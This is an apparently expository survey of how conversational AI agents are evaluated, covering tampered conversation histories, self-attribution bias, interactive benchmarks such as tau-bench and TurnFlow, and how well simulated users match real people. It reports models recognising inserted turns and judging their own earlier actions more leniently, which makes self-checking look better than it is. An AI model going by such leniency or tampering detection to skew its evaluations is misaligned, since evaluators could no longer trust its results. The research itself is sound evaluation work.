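In a normal benchmark, the agent isn't asked who wrote its history. To test how models behave under this condition, Wang and colleagues replaced one assistant turn in each of 198 existing conversations with text from another source. They gave 14 models both the altered and original conversations and asked for help continuing. Each model mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of its replies, and models continued the task about equally often whether or not a turn had been replaced.

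Models sometimes ignored an inserted turn even when they could detect it. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, the inserted reply was about a software library. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked directly, but when asked only to continue the conversation, it ignored the stray message and gave sensible advice about the original subject.

*Prefill awareness*, an earlier forum post by four of the same researchers, including Africa and Souly, also called the ability shallow and inconsistent, and said that it rarely showed up unprompted. This is the best evidence that fixed histories often don't cause this kind of harm. However, the researchers only sorted replies into broad types, such as continuing or refusing, so they would have missed a change in quality. The tested models also hadn't written the original turns, so the experiment shows how models react when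 the author changes partway through a conversation, which needn't happen in a fixed history from a single source.

### How models respond to their own text

A model can react to a foreign turn without commenting on it. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, looked for such reactions in how certain models are about the next word. They measured entropy,

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log p_v,$$

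where $p_v$ is the probability that the model gives to word $v$ (strictly, a word or part of a word). Entropy is 0 if the model is sure of the next word and about 0.69 if it is split evenly between two.

Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each then processed all five sets of answers as if it had written them. Every model had its lowest entropy on the answers it had actually written. If one model's writing were simply more predictable, all five would have had their lowest entropy on that model's answers. Llama-3.1-70B showed no such difference before it was trained as an assistant. The effect was also nearly absent in models with around two billion parameters and largest in those with around 70 billion.

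Part of the explanation is surprise. G. and Lindsey added a single word to a text and measured how the entropy of the next prediction changed. If $S$ is the surprise of the added word (the negative logarithm of its probability), the change was roughly

$$\frac{\Delta H}{H} \approx a \cdot \frac{S - H}{H} + \beta.$$

When $a$ is positive, an unexpected word makes the model less certain about what follows. In chat format, $\beta$ was strongly negative, so the model became more certain even when a word was as surprising as expected. A model's own text contains few surprising words, so the model grows more certain as the text continues. The researchers call this recognition, but it may only mean that the model's own text is easy for it to predict.

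The same inserted words can affect a model differently depending on what it was about to write. When a reply is made to begin with "Haggis is", that matches what the model would have written after "Describe haggis", but after "Think of a food" it would probably have named another food. Llama's entropy over the rest of the reply was higher with the second prompt for all eight subjects tested. Inserted turns could therefore make replies more variable in a fixed-history test than in the agent's own conversation, though the experiment didn't measure whether the replies were worse.

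Llama could also report insertions when asked, but through a different internal process. It seemed to compare its answer with a plan formed while reading the question. The researchers inserted an opening about haggis into Llama's answer to "Think of a food", then replaced its internal record of the question with the record for "Describe haggis". Llama then stopped reporting the insertion. Changing only the part of the record related to surprise had no effect. An evaluator who relies on the model's own report could therefore miss the change in certainty. These experiments used older open models and simple prompts, so the results may not hold for current agents in long tasks.

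### When the label "assistant" is enough

Some experiments suggest that models accept inserted text too readily. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) placed identical errors in the user's message or in the assistant's reply. A typical item asks for 1 + 1 and supplies the answer 3. Tsui defines the blind spot as the proportional drop in correct final answers when the error is in the assistant's reply instead of the user's message. It averaged 64.5% across 14 open models that don't reason before answering. At that rate, a model that recovers from 60 of 100 errors in the user's message would recover from about 21 of the same errors in its own reply.

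None of the models had written these errors, yet they treated them differently depending on whether the errors appeared in a user turn or an assistant turn. Reasoning models showed little or no gap between the two. The design doesn't fully match a fixed history, because the model continued the faulty reply directly instead of answering a new user message. Tsui also notes that the experiment tests the effect of a turn's role, not of who actually wrote it.

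In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) had ten models rate the correctness or risk of actions such as code changes. They varied whether the model or another source had produced the action, and whether it appeared in a user's message or as the model's own earlier turn. Models were most lenient towards actions that they had produced and that appeared as their own turns. The bias was much weaker or absent for actions from other sources. Telling a model "you wrote this" had little effect.

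For example, when a user presented code that GPT-5 had written, GPT-5 rated a working solution higher than a faulty one 99% of the time. When the same code was in GPT-5's own previous turn, this fell to 92%. Khullar and colleagues point out that a test with fixed examples can therefore make an agent look better at checking its own work than it is.

### Which way the score moves, and what helps

An agent that does not treat the history as its own will probably score too high on tests that reward breaking with that history, by correcting an error or stopping misconduct. It will probably score too low when the right reply must stay consistent with the history, as in MultiChallenge's self-coherence items, because it may return to its own view. For ordinary requests, the small number of unprompted comments suggests a smaller effect, but nobody has measured it in points on a standard benchmark.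 The newest models in these studies are Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, so the figures may be out of date.

The easiest precaution is to read the raw requests that the agent receives, not just the transcript viewer, and remove anything that reveals where a turn came from. Conversations from different models should have the same layout and tool-call format.

Evaluators should also add a control in which the agent continues conversations it really held. They should save and reload these with the same software as the inserted ones, so that any traces the software leaves appear in both, and compare successes with successes and failures with failures. If the agent never produces the behaviour being studied, as with serious misconduct, this control isn't possible. Evaluators should then state that how often the agent disowns inserted turns can't be interpreted as how often it recognises that they aren't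 its own.

Agents detect inserted turns less often when the turns match their own style. When Wang and colleagues gave Opus 4.5 five of its own normal replies to imitate while writing the insertions, its detection rates fell from 34%, 35% and 9% to 6%, 0% and 0%. Resistance fell less, since the inserted opinions were still not its own. Just telling one model to write like another may not work. In the experiment with replaced turns, several models found such imitations slightly more suspicious than ordinary replacements. Also, if the insertions match each agent's style, the agents no longer receive identical histories, which were the main attraction of the design.

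Evaluators should report detection and resistance separately, because a model that never says an inserted turn isn't its own may still depart from the history. They should ask the detection question after the scored reply and report its wording. For complete earlier turns, Opus 4.5's detection accuracy rose from near chance to about 70% when it could reason first or had a detailed explanation of prefilling. Evaluators shouldn't warn the agent beforehand. A warning raised Opus 4.5's resistance by 17 to 45 percentage points, but with complete earlier turns it also raised the share of its own genuine answers that the model abandoned from 1% to 12%.

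## How does an evaluation generate a new conversation for each agent?

In interactive evaluation, the evaluator prepares a situation instead of a conversation history. The agent and a simulated user then write the whole conversation, with no inserted turns. Each agent has a different conversation, so the evaluator can't make the test fair by giving every agent the same text.

### From scenario to saved conversation

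Most interactive benchmarks follow the same steps:

1. The evaluator writes a scenario, which gives the user a goal and some facts that the agent doesn't have. If the agent will work with a database, the scenario also sets its starting contents.
2. The user sends an opening message.
3. The agent replies, calling tools first if it needs to.
4. The simulator reads the reply, along with the scenario and the earlier conversation, and writes the next user message.
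5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until the simulator ends the conversation or it reaches a set length.
6. The software saves the whole trajectory for scoring.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enjoy Your Talk*, write this loop out as an algorithm for testing chat assistants on personal conversations. Each scenario lists the user's personality, topic and starting mood, what the user asks for and privately wants, and what the user should have achieved by the end. With each new message, the simulator also reports whether the user has reached that goal. The details of the loop vary between benchmarks:

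| | τ-bench | Enjoy Your Talk | TurnFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| What only the user's side knows | A written brief | Mood, intentions and final goal | Facts, constraints and an order for revealing them |
| Opening message | The simulator writes it in each run | Comes with the scenario | Comes with the scenario |
| What ends the conversation | A stop signal from the simulator, or 30 agent actions | Two reports in a row that the user has reached the goal, or ten exchanges | The agent's answer to a planned final request |

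In τ-bench, two agents can get different first messages on the same task before either has written anything. Giving both agents the same prewritten first message removes this difference without any drawback.

### What equal treatment means

Call the scenario $s$. In the notation of the first section, the simulator draws the next user message from $P(\cdot \mid s, h_t, r_t)$. Leaving out tool calls, the probability of a whole conversation of $T$ exchanges is

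$$P(q_1 \mid s)\, \prod_{t=1}^{T} \pi(r_t \mid h_t)\, \prod_{t=1}^{T-1} P(q_{t+1} \mid s, h_t, r_t).$$

The agent appears only in the factors $\pi$, so if two agents face the same scenarios and the same simulator, any difference between their true average scores comes from their replies, including how those replies affect the user's later messages. Each agent continues its own histories, so the context bias is zero for these simulated users. Whether the scores hold for real users depends on how closely the simulator resembles them.

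Equal treatment therefore means giving every agent the same scenarios, rules for the user, environment and length limit, though the wording of the conversations may differ. In τ-bench, each tool is a fixed function, so the same call on the same data always returns the same result. The length limit is not entirely neutral, because the 30 actions include tool calls as well as messages, so an agent that looks up more has fewer messages left for the user.

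The conversations also differ by chance because Yao and colleagues let the simulator vary its wording at random. One agent may get a more forthcoming customer than another on the same task. This is one reason they ran each task at least three times. Fixing the random numbers wouldn't keep the conversations the same for long, since the simulator receives different text as soon as the agents' replies differ.

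One simulator may also suit some agents better than others, for example if it more easily follows text that resembles its own. Gong and colleagues require the simulator, agent and judge to come from different model families, but in their main runs Gemini 3.1 Pro is the simulator, the judge and one of the 17 agents.

### One τ-bench task from start to finish

In one retail task from the original τ-bench, the simulator plays Yusuf Rossi, using a brief that includes a postcode and an order number. According to the brief, Rossi wants to exchange a mechanical keyboard for a similar one with clicky switches, and a smart thermostat for one that works with Google Home. If the shop has no full-size clicky keyboard with RGB (multicoloured) lighting, Rossi will take one without a backlight. Rossi is also detail-oriented and wants everything dealt with in one go.

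The agent, GPT-4o in this run, sees none of this. It has the shop's policy, the conversation and 15 tools. Seven change the database, for instance by cancelling an order, and the others look things up, do arithmetic or transfer the customer to a human. As in the Mei Davis task, the policy allows only one exchange per order. It also requires the agent to remind the customer to list every item before the exchange.

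Rossi opens by mentioning "a couple of exchanges". The agent asks for an email address to confirm Rossi's identity. The brief doesn't contain one, so the simulator improvises, saying Rossi would rather not share it and offering a name and postcode instead. The agent finds the account and asks which items Rossi wants to exchange. Rossi describes only the keyboard, introducing it with "Starting with". The keyboard Rossi prefers is out of stock, so the agent offers two others. Rossi agrees to the one without a backlight, and the agent files the exchange.

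The agent asks only now if there is anything else. Rossi brings up the thermostat, and the agent finds the right model and gets consent again. This time the tool returns an error, because the order is no longer marked as delivered. The agent mistakes the error for a system fault and transfers Rossi to a human. It has used 14 of its 30 actions.

The answer key for this task contains one database change, which exchanges both items for two particular replacements and uses Rossi's credit card for the price difference. The scoring program compares the database at the end of the conversation with the one this change would produce. The agent exchanged only the keyboard, so the run scores 0. The score doesn't depend on the wording of the conversation or on any lookups the agent made.

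This method needs a brief that leads to exactly one correct outcome. If a brief left out the payment method, for example, the simulator might choose a different one in each run. Yao and colleagues therefore ran every retail task more than 40 times with GPT-4 Turbo and checked the tasks it rarely or never passed. They acknowledge that refining the briefs on one model's conversations may have biased the tasks. Some errors remained. According to Princeton HAL's leaderboard page, *τ-bench (airline, original)*, 24 of the 50 original airline tasks have known problems, such as wrong answer keys or contradictory policies. Even though every agent faces the same wrong key, it distorts the comparison if agents lose points for following the policy correctly.

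Interactive tests can also show how an agent's mistake affects the user's decisions. Yao and colleagues note that if an agent quotes a wrong price, the user may cancel or exchange something because of it.

### Letting the user act

In τ-bench, the user can only talk. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added a phone company whose customers also have to act. The simulated user has a simulated phone and 30 tools for reading and changing its settings, such as a switch for airplane mode. The agent can work with the company's records but can't see or operate the phone directly. If a customer has no mobile data, the agent may have to ask what the status bar shows, and the simulated user calls a tool to find out instead of making up an answer. The agent can also affect the phone through the customer's account, for example by enabling roaming so that the phone can roam.

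A program builds these tasks by combining small faults. Each fault comes with a function that causes it (such as turning on airplane mode), the actions that fix it, and a check on the result (such as whether the phone has service). This produced 2,285 tasks, and the benchmark uses 114 of them. To score a run, a program applies the checks to the final state of the phone and the records, so the steps the agent took don't affect the score.

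The phone also gives the simulator fewer chances to make mistakes. Barres and colleagues had two people review each of 200 conversations for mistakes by the simulator. The reviewers found at least one mistake in 47% of the airline conversations, 40% of the retail ones and 16% of the phone ones. They found mistakes that made the task impossible in 13%, 12% and 6%, respectively. The retail and phone samples had only 50 conversations each. The drop from 40% to 16% is still unlikely to be due to chance, but the drop from 12% to 6%, which is six conversations to three, could easily be. The phone tasks also differ from the retail tasks in ways other than the user's tools, and the researchers had not yet tried such tools in the older domains.

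The latest version is τ³-bench, which Sierra, the company behind the series, released on 18 March 2026. According to Sierra's *τ³-Bench* announcement (2026), it corrects tasks in the three existing domains and adds a banking domain, where the agent has to search 698 documents for the relevant rules and for some of its tools. At release, GPT-5.2 had the best score on the banking tasks, about 25%. Barres reports that the best score was 37.4% by May.

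The other addition, *τ-Voice* (2026), turns the conversations into live phone calls with accents and background noise. The simulated caller can interrupt or push ahead when the agent hesitates, and the evaluator sets how patient the caller is. These settings must also be the same for every agent. An offshoot from September, *τ^τ-Bench* (2026), tests agents on building customer-service agents and simulates both the client who orders one and the customers who use it.

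### How BRIDGE decides what the user says

Conversations in *TurnFlow* are about everyday matters, so its user simulator, BRIDGE, has no database or phone to keep it consistent with the facts. BRIDGE uses language models for some parts of the user's side and fixed rules for the rest. Each scenario contains facts, constraints, a personality and an ordered list of aims. An aim usually covers one user message and specifies which facts that message should reveal.

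In one scenario, the user is planning a week of work communications. One day, the user has to be on a live call at 4:30 pm but leaves the office at 4:15. After revealing both facts, the user asks for a plan for the week, and the agent passes only if it catches the conflict. BRIDGE writes each message in three steps:

1. A language model reads the agent's latest reply together with the current aim and the relevant hidden constraints. It records what the agent did and asked, which conditions the reply meets or violates, and what information is missing.
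2. Fixed rules choose the user's action from this record, in a set order of priority. The user may correct the agent, supply information, point out a contradiction, insist on a constraint or close the topic.
3. A language model puts the chosen action into words that suit the user's personality.

Suppose the agent asks whether the user will be at work for the call. The first model would record the question, the rules could select the departure time as the answer, and the second model might write, "Actually, I'm out the door at 4:15 that day." The rules decide what to reveal and the second model only writes the message, so a researcher can check the decision separately from the wording.

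The rules treat two replies alike if they have the same consequence for the current aim, even if the agents phrase them differently. This is a sensible way to treat agents equally, but it depends on the first model interpreting both replies correctly. If that model misses a question at the end of a long reply, a wordy agent gets less information than a brief one that asked the same question.

### Testing BRIDGE against two simpler simulators

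*TurnFlow* compares BRIDGE with two other simulators on 40 scenarios. The free simulator received the full scenario and chose what to reveal and when. The preassigned-action simulator followed turn-by-turn instructions written before the conversation, and a language model supplied the wording. All three simulators used the same language model and talked to the same agent.

People then checked each conversation. A conversation passed only if the user made the planned final request at the right point, disclosed every critical fact correctly, and did not give away the answer, contradict earlier messages or change the premise.

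| What the scenario tests | Free | Preassigned actions | BRIDGE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping up with changing constraints | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Noticing that a plan has outgrown the user's means | 1 of 8 | 3 of 8 | 6 of 8 |
| Combining constraints from different turns | 0 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| Putting a firm rule before a preference | 2 of 8 | 5 of 8 | 7 of 8 |
| Going back to an unresolved decision | 0 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
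| All scenarios | 3 of 40 | 14 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

In the communications scenario, the free simulator let the conversation end without asking for the weekly plan. The preassigned-action simulator asked for the plan but never mentioned leaving at 4:15, so no agent could have found the conflict. In another scenario, a parent has to choose a children's camp that fits a budget and doesn't clash with a Saturday swimming lesson. The free simulator moved the lesson and raised the budget, which made the wrong camp acceptable. The preassigned-action simulator said that only one camp would work and then picked the other.

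The gaps between the simulators are far too large to be chance, although with 40 scenarios BRIDGE's true pass rate could be anywhere from about 74% to 95%. The simulator with a fixed plan stuck to the scenario less reliably than BRIDGE. A plan made in advance can't adapt when a conversation goes off course, but BRIDGE reacts to the agent, so it can supply a missing fact or return to the planned request.

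The test has two weaknesses. BRIDGE's designers wrote the criteria, which reward it for carrying out an evaluation as planned, as it was built to do, even though a real parent might well stretch the budget. More importantly for comparing agents, every conversation in the test involved the same agent, so the results don't show whether BRIDGE is equally reliable with others. If it omitted a critical fact in 10% of one agent's conversations and 25% of another's, the two agents would be evaluated under different conditions.

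A separate experiment suggests that agents' results don't depend heavily on the language model inside BRIDGE. The researchers replaced that model with each of two others and retested four agents on 100 scenarios. No agent's pass rate changed by more than four points, and the agents' order stayed the same. With one of the replacements, however, the second agent's lead over the third shrank from four points to one.

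### The choice between freedom and control

A simulator that can say anything may reveal a fact to one agent but not to the next. Tighter control reduces this variation, but too much control makes $P(q_{t+1} \mid s, h_t, r_t)$ independent of $r_t$. The simulator then becomes a scripted user and produces the same mismatches. Control can also change the difficulty. In *TurnFlow*, plainly worded templates raised the pass rate.

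BRIDGE compromises by using its aims to fix the order of topics and the final request, while letting the agent's replies affect how the user reaches them. If an agent spots the conflict early and proposes a different plan, the user may still request the original one. The TurnFlow team acknowledges that a conversation with a real person could branch much more freely.

By contrast, the phone in τ²-bench determines the facts but leaves the simulator free to choose its words. This method is probably better where it's available, but many subjects have no equivalent of a phone. Researchers are still working on the problem. *ARGUS* (October 2026) uses τ³-bench to compare simulators, including one that tracks which of the user's goals remain.

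### Does a good question make the test easier?

Rossi's task would have been easier for an agent that asked, "Is there anything else from this order you'd like to exchange?" before filing the first exchange. The agent in the example asked only after filing it. It might also have passed without asking if the simulator had happened to name both items at the start.

A hypothetical calculation separates these two routes to success. Let $v$ be the probability that the simulator names both items unprompted before the exchange, and $a$ the probability that the agent asks when it hasn't. Suppose an agent completes 90% of runs in which it learns of both items in time, and none of the others. Its pass rate is then

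$$0.9\,\big[v + (1 - v)\,a\big].$$

A careful agent might ask 80% of the time and a hasty one 30% of the time. If the simulator names both items in 20% of runs, the careful agent passes 76% and the hasty one 40%. If it names both in 80% of runs, they pass 86% and 77%. The gap shrinks from 36 points to 9, even though the agents are the same. A simulator that volunteers too much therefore raises scores and makes it harder to distinguish agents that ask from agents that don't.

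It is fair that the careful agent gets an easier task, because both agents start with the same customer and the same rule, and the hasty agent would have got the same answer if it had asked. Finding out what someone needs is a large part of customer service, so the test should reward it. It would be unfair if the simulator revealed more to one agent for an irrelevant reason, such as a chattier style. An evaluator can check for this by asking the simulator the same question in several agents' styles and counting how often it reveals the fact.

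A better objection to rewarding questions is that they take up the user's time. In τ-bench, an agent can ask several unnecessary questions and still score 1 if it stays within 30 actions, though a real customer might have left by then. The score measures whether the agent can get the information, but not whether it can do so without annoying the user.

Barres and colleagues measured how much of the difficulty comes from dealing with the user. In one version of the phone tasks, the agent received a written summary of the problem and controlled the phone itself. When the agent had to work through a user instead, GPT-4.1's success rate was 18 percentage points lower and o4-mini's was 25 points lower. The drop includes the difficulty of both getting information from the user and guiding them through the steps. These are 2025 models, and newer ones may lose less.

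They also gave some simulated users the personality of a 64-year-old retired librarian who finds technology overwhelming and shares information only when asked. Agents tended to do worse with the librarian than with a more confident office administrator. Surprisingly, they did no better, and sometimes worse, with users who had no personality description than with the librarian. Each task used only one of these three settings, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the pattern.

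### Earlier routes: self-play and volunteers

Before language models could follow a detailed brief, researchers generated new conversations in other ways. In *Approximating Interactive Human Evaluation with Self-Play for Open-Domain Dialog Systems*, Ghandeharioun, Shen and colleagues (2019) had each chatbot talk to itself for 100 conversations of ten turns. They measured features such as sentiment, similarity between neighbouring turns and the use of questions, and combined these into a score, using the weights that best predicted people's ratings of conversations with other chatbots. The scores correlated above 0.7 with people's ratings of the chatbots being evaluated.

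Self-play can expose faults that a fixed history can't. In one example, a chatbot answers "you're weird" with "i'm sorry", which looks fine on its own, but in a live conversation the same chatbot apologizes again and again. Self-play doesn't give every agent the same user, however, because each chatbot's partner shares that chatbot's habits. It suits casual chat, where neither side has a task or facts hidden from the other.

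*Interactive Evaluation of Dialog Track at DSTC9* (Mehri, Feng and colleagues, 2022) describes a research competition track with a fixed-history part and an interactive part, in which real people talked with the systems. In the fixed-history part, crowd workers rated replies to 100 histories. This test barely separated the 33 systems, since 27 scored between 4.1 and 4.3 out of 5 and three tied for first place. The paper also cites earlier work in which the best systems matched people on single replies but fell short over whole conversations.

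Mehri and colleagues recruited unpaid volunteers for the interactive part through Facebook advertisements, arguing that paid users often do the minimum. They spent 2,500 dollars on advertising and collected 4,651 conversations with 11 systems, at about 54 cents each. The paid conversations that Dou and colleagues collected cost about 11 dollars each, though these were much longer. The volunteers also left comments, corrections and likes or dislikes without any reward. Nobody gave them a scenario, so the systems talked to different people with different interests. The researchers ran all the systems over the same period to make the conditions comparable on average.

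Crowd workers later rated only the conversations with at least four turns, which excluded 36% of the total. Some users in the excluded conversations may have clicked on an advertisement out of curiosity and left, whatever the system wrote. Others may have left because the first reply was poor, and excluding their conversations favours the systems that gave those replies.

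## How well do simulated users stand in for people?

An interactive test shows how an agent does with simulated users, without context bias, but developers want to know how it will do with people. Researchers have measured whether simulators follow their brief, which means pursuing the given goal and withholding facts until the agent asks. They have also measured whether simulators sound like people and whether they rank agents in the same order as people would, which is the main purpose of a benchmark. A simulator that does well on one of these measures often does badly on another.

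### The same errands with people

The choice of simulator can change an agent's score a lot. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran τ-bench's 115 retail tasks with GPT-4o as the agent and changed only the model that played the customer. GPT-4o succeeded on 67.0% of the tasks with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure averages three runs, and the gap is about three standard errors, although it is the widest between any two of the four simulators they tried. The benchmark may also have been in Sonnet 4.5's training data.

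They then replaced the simulator with people. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each read the briefs for four tasks and played the customer in a chat window, again with GPT-4o as the agent. The researchers had selected 18 tasks by running the benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both customer and agent, then taking three tasks from each of six difficulty levels, ranging from no successes to five. This selection set the average success rate with the simulator at 50%. With US participants, it was 45.2%.

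The five-point gap hides larger ones. On the tasks that had never succeeded with the simulator, US participants succeeded 30.8% of the time. On the tasks that had succeeded 60% of the time, they managed only 39.0%. Errors in opposite directions cancel in an average, so Seshadri and colleagues adapted a measure called expected calibration error, which adds up their sizes instead:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_i w_i\,\big|s_i^{\text{people}} - s_i^{\text{simulator}}\big|.$$

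Here $s_i$ is the agent's success rate at difficulty level $i$, and $w_i$ is the share of the human conversations at that level. For US participants the error was 15.1 points.

Part of that error would appear even with a perfect simulator, because the same five runs were used both to sort the tasks and to calculate the simulator's success rates. A task with a true success rate of 20% has about a one-in-three chance of failing all five runs, and would then be counted as one that never succeeds. If the tasks' true success rates were spread evenly from 0 to 100%, people who behaved exactly like the simulator would still produce an expected error of at least 9 points. Running the simulator again on the same 18 tasks would show how much of the 15.1-point error reflects a real difference between the simulator and people. The overestimate on the 60% tasks is harder to explain this way, since repeated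 runs on those tasks should have stayed close to 60%.

The comparison between groups of people is sturdier, because every group faced the same tasks and the same simulated rates.

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| India, aged 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
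| Kenya, aged 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, aged 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The gap between speakers of the two American dialects remained significant after the researchers controlled for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. It was widest among people aged 55 and over, at 52.1% versus 33.4%, though the smaller of these two groups had only 22 people. The differences between countries could be due to chance. The simulator's average is almost exactly right for speakers of Standard American English, so a developer who checked it only with them would miss that the agent serves other customers less well.

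Conversations with people and with simulators also fail for different reasons. The researchers read 45 failed conversations of each kind. They blamed the agent alone in 49% of the simulated ones and 24% of the human ones, and found the user at fault in 62% of the human ones. This comparison probably overstates how often real customers would be to blame. The participants were paid to act out someone else's errand and could miss a line of the brief, whereas a real customer is unlikely to forget what they wanted to return.

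### Sounding human and getting the right success rate

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, ran a larger comparison with the same benchmark. They recruited 451 people, had three separate groups each cover all 165 retail and airline tasks, and compared the results with those of 31 simulators. The three groups show how much people differ from one another, a baseline the smaller study lacked.

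Their index averages six scores out of 100. Four compare the simulator's behaviour with people's: style, how the user gives information, how they ask for clarification, and how they react to errors. For each feature, such as politeness, the score is $2\min(M,H)/(M+H)$, where $M$ is the simulator's rate and $H$ is the human one. A simulator that uses "please" twice as often as people gets 67. The fifth score is based on the calibration error, and the sixth on how closely the simulator's ratings of the agent match people's. The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7 when compared with one another.

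The simulators were too cooperative and too alike in style. They gave complete information early, rarely seemed unsure, and tended to change course after an agent's mistake without complaining. Zhou, Sun and colleagues call this an "easy mode" and report that it raises agents' success rates above those with human users. Seshadri and colleagues found politeness markers in 39% of simulated customers' turns, compared with 20% of people's.

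These differences in manner are a poor guide to the success rate. GPT-4o had one of the least human styles of the simulators in the main results, with 31.5 out of 100, but the lowest calibration error, at 9.6 points. The groups of people differed from one another by 8.1 points on the same measure, so GPT-4o was about as good a substitute for a group of people as another group would have been. Qwen3-235B had the most human style, with 60.8, and a calibration error of 11.7 points. GPT-5.1 reacted to errors more like people than the others did, and yet its calibration error was 17.2 points. (These errors are lower than the 15.1 points in the smaller study partly because Zhou, Sun and colleagues sorted tasks by their average success across all the simulators, which leaves less room for chance.)

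Both studies with people tested a single agent, so they show how wrong a simulator's success rate can be for that agent, but not whether the error would be the same for another.

### Obeying the brief

A simulated user can sound natural and still spoil a test by doing something its instructions forbid. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) measures only whether simulators follow their instructions. A language model wrote four to eight yes-or-no criteria for each of 375 tasks from the τ-bench family, such as whether the user waited to be asked before giving a phone number. A conversation counts as faithful if the simulator meets every applicable criterion, regardless of what the agent did.

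GPT-5.5 was the agent in every conversation, and seven models took turns simulating the user. The agent's average success rate ranged from 64.4% to 79.6%, and the choice of simulator accounts for the entire 15.2-point spread. In 24.4% of the successful conversations, the simulator had not followed its instructions. One opened a call to the phone company with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002." Another said it was turning off airplane mode but never did.

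The agent's score does not help find such faults. As simulated users, Qwen3.6-35B followed its whole brief in 61% of conversations and Gemma-31B in 85%, yet the agent succeeded slightly more often with Qwen (78% against 74%). When a simulator abandoned its goal, the agent's success rate fell by 52 percentage points on average, but this happened in only 134 of 2,618 conversations. Simulators more often gave information before the agent asked for it (480 cases). This lowered the success rate by just 4 points on average, and in some pairings of simulator and domain it was associated with higher success.

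Early disclosure can still distort an evaluation. In the successful conversations, GPT-5.5 made about one tool call fewer when the user had volunteered too much, so the disclosure removed part of the work the task was meant to test. GPT-5.5 is also a strong agent that would probably have asked for the missing facts. A weaker agent that forgets to ask would gain much more from a talkative user, as in the earlier example of the careful and hasty agents. Jain and Sandhu would need a second agent to test this.

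Their criteria have gaps too. Claude Opus 4.8 both wrote the criteria and judged whether they were met. For the phone tasks, a program could independently check whether the user had changed the required settings. In 23 of the 54 conversations where the user had missed a required change, every criterion was still marked as met.

### Do simulators rank agents as people do?

The most encouraging results come from Dou and colleagues, who collected human ratings for 909 conversations in which workers used nine assistants for maths tutoring or writing documents. They had GPT-4o play each user again and a language model rate the assistant. They grouped the ratings by assistant and by difficulty or document type, giving 27 groups for each task, and compared them with the human ratings. When the simulator's prompt contained only the task and background information, the rank correlation with the human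 ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. Adding a profile of the individual user, with details such as message length, feedback habits and what the student already understood, raised the correlations to 0.77 and 0.70. The simulated evaluation cost less than 3% as much as the human one.

A correlation of 0.7 or more is good enough to identify a weak assistant, but it is weaker evidence of how the strong ones rank. In document writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except the two small Phi-3 models, so much of the 0.70 correlation may come from distinguishing those two from the rest. In tutoring, the groups differ in problem difficulty as well as in assistant, so a simulator would produce some correlation just by having more trouble with hard problems, as people do.

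Self-play, in which a system talks to a copy of itself, can rank systems in the right order even when it overstates their scores. In the game used in Fried, Chiu and Klein (2021), *Reference-Centric Models for Grounded Collaborative Dialogue*, two players each see seven dots, share between four and six of them, and have to agree on one that both can see. On the hardest boards, where they share only four, the new system succeeded in 62.4% of self-play games and an earlier system in 50.7%. Both did worse with people, since a copy of a system uses words just as that system expects. The new system still won, and its relative lead grew from 23% to 50% because self-play had inflated the weaker system's score proportionally more. It also stayed ahead when Fried and colleagues kept only the more skilled players. But with only two systems compared, the matching order is weak evidence that self-play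 ranks systems reliably.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) compare rankings more directly in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*. They took 351 real sessions in which people worked with agents on things like web apps and designs, and had six simulators replay the users with nine agents. They based the reference ranking on real users' reactions in about 1,000 other sessions per agent. They scored each simulator on whether it ranked the agents correctly, whether its simulated users as a group behaved like real ones, and whether each replay kept the original user's goal, requirements and manner.

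| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Behaviour as a group | Match to the individual |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimulatorArena's method | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| User profile, Claude Sonnet 5 | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| User profile, GPT-5.6 Terra | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| User profile, GPT-5.6 Luna | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-Bench's method | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, trained as a simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

Dou and colleagues' method ranked the agents best, though it came joint fourth for matching the individual user. Its ranking of the nine agents had a Kendall correlation of 0.67 with the reference, which means it put 30 of the 36 pairs of agents in the right order. Sonnet 5, the most lifelike simulator overall, got 26 right. The agents in the reversed pairs may have had similar scores. The same language model also classified the real and the simulated reactions, so it could have made the same mistakes in both.

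A realistic simulated user can still give useless feedback. In one replayed conversation, a person had asked for a logo and a banner for a video channel. One agent delivered both images and another delivered only instructions for making them in a different program, but the simulated user called each result "perfect".

To test whether existing checks catch such faults, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues planted ten in a simulator. For example, they told it to approve broken work, forget the user's requirements, or excuse one favoured agent's errors. The measures from three earlier evaluation methods each caught five or six of the ten. None caught the favouritism, which is visible only when someone compares agents, because each conversation looks plausible on its own. The combined scores from these methods even ranked simulators that approved broken work above those that did not.

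The researchers' own set of measures detected all ten faults, which might be expected because they chose the faults and designed the measures. One weakness was that the score for group behaviour went up when the researchers cut conversations short. The normal simulator wrote more messages than real users, so the cuts brought the simulated users closer to the human average.

### When the simulator is told how the conversation ends

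Evaluators often want to test an agent with a particular kind of user, such as someone who becomes frustrated. A common method is to have a language model label complete recorded conversations with what happened in them, then train a simulator to write the user's messages given the label. In *Controllable User Simulation*, Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues (2026) prove that this method lets the recorded agent's behavior affect the test of a new agent, because the labels depend on that behavior. A customer may have become frustrated because the old agent was unhelpful, but the simulator will still express frustration with a new agent that does everything right. The researchers call this error look-ahead bias because the simulator's early messages depend on information from the end of a conversation that hasn't taken place.

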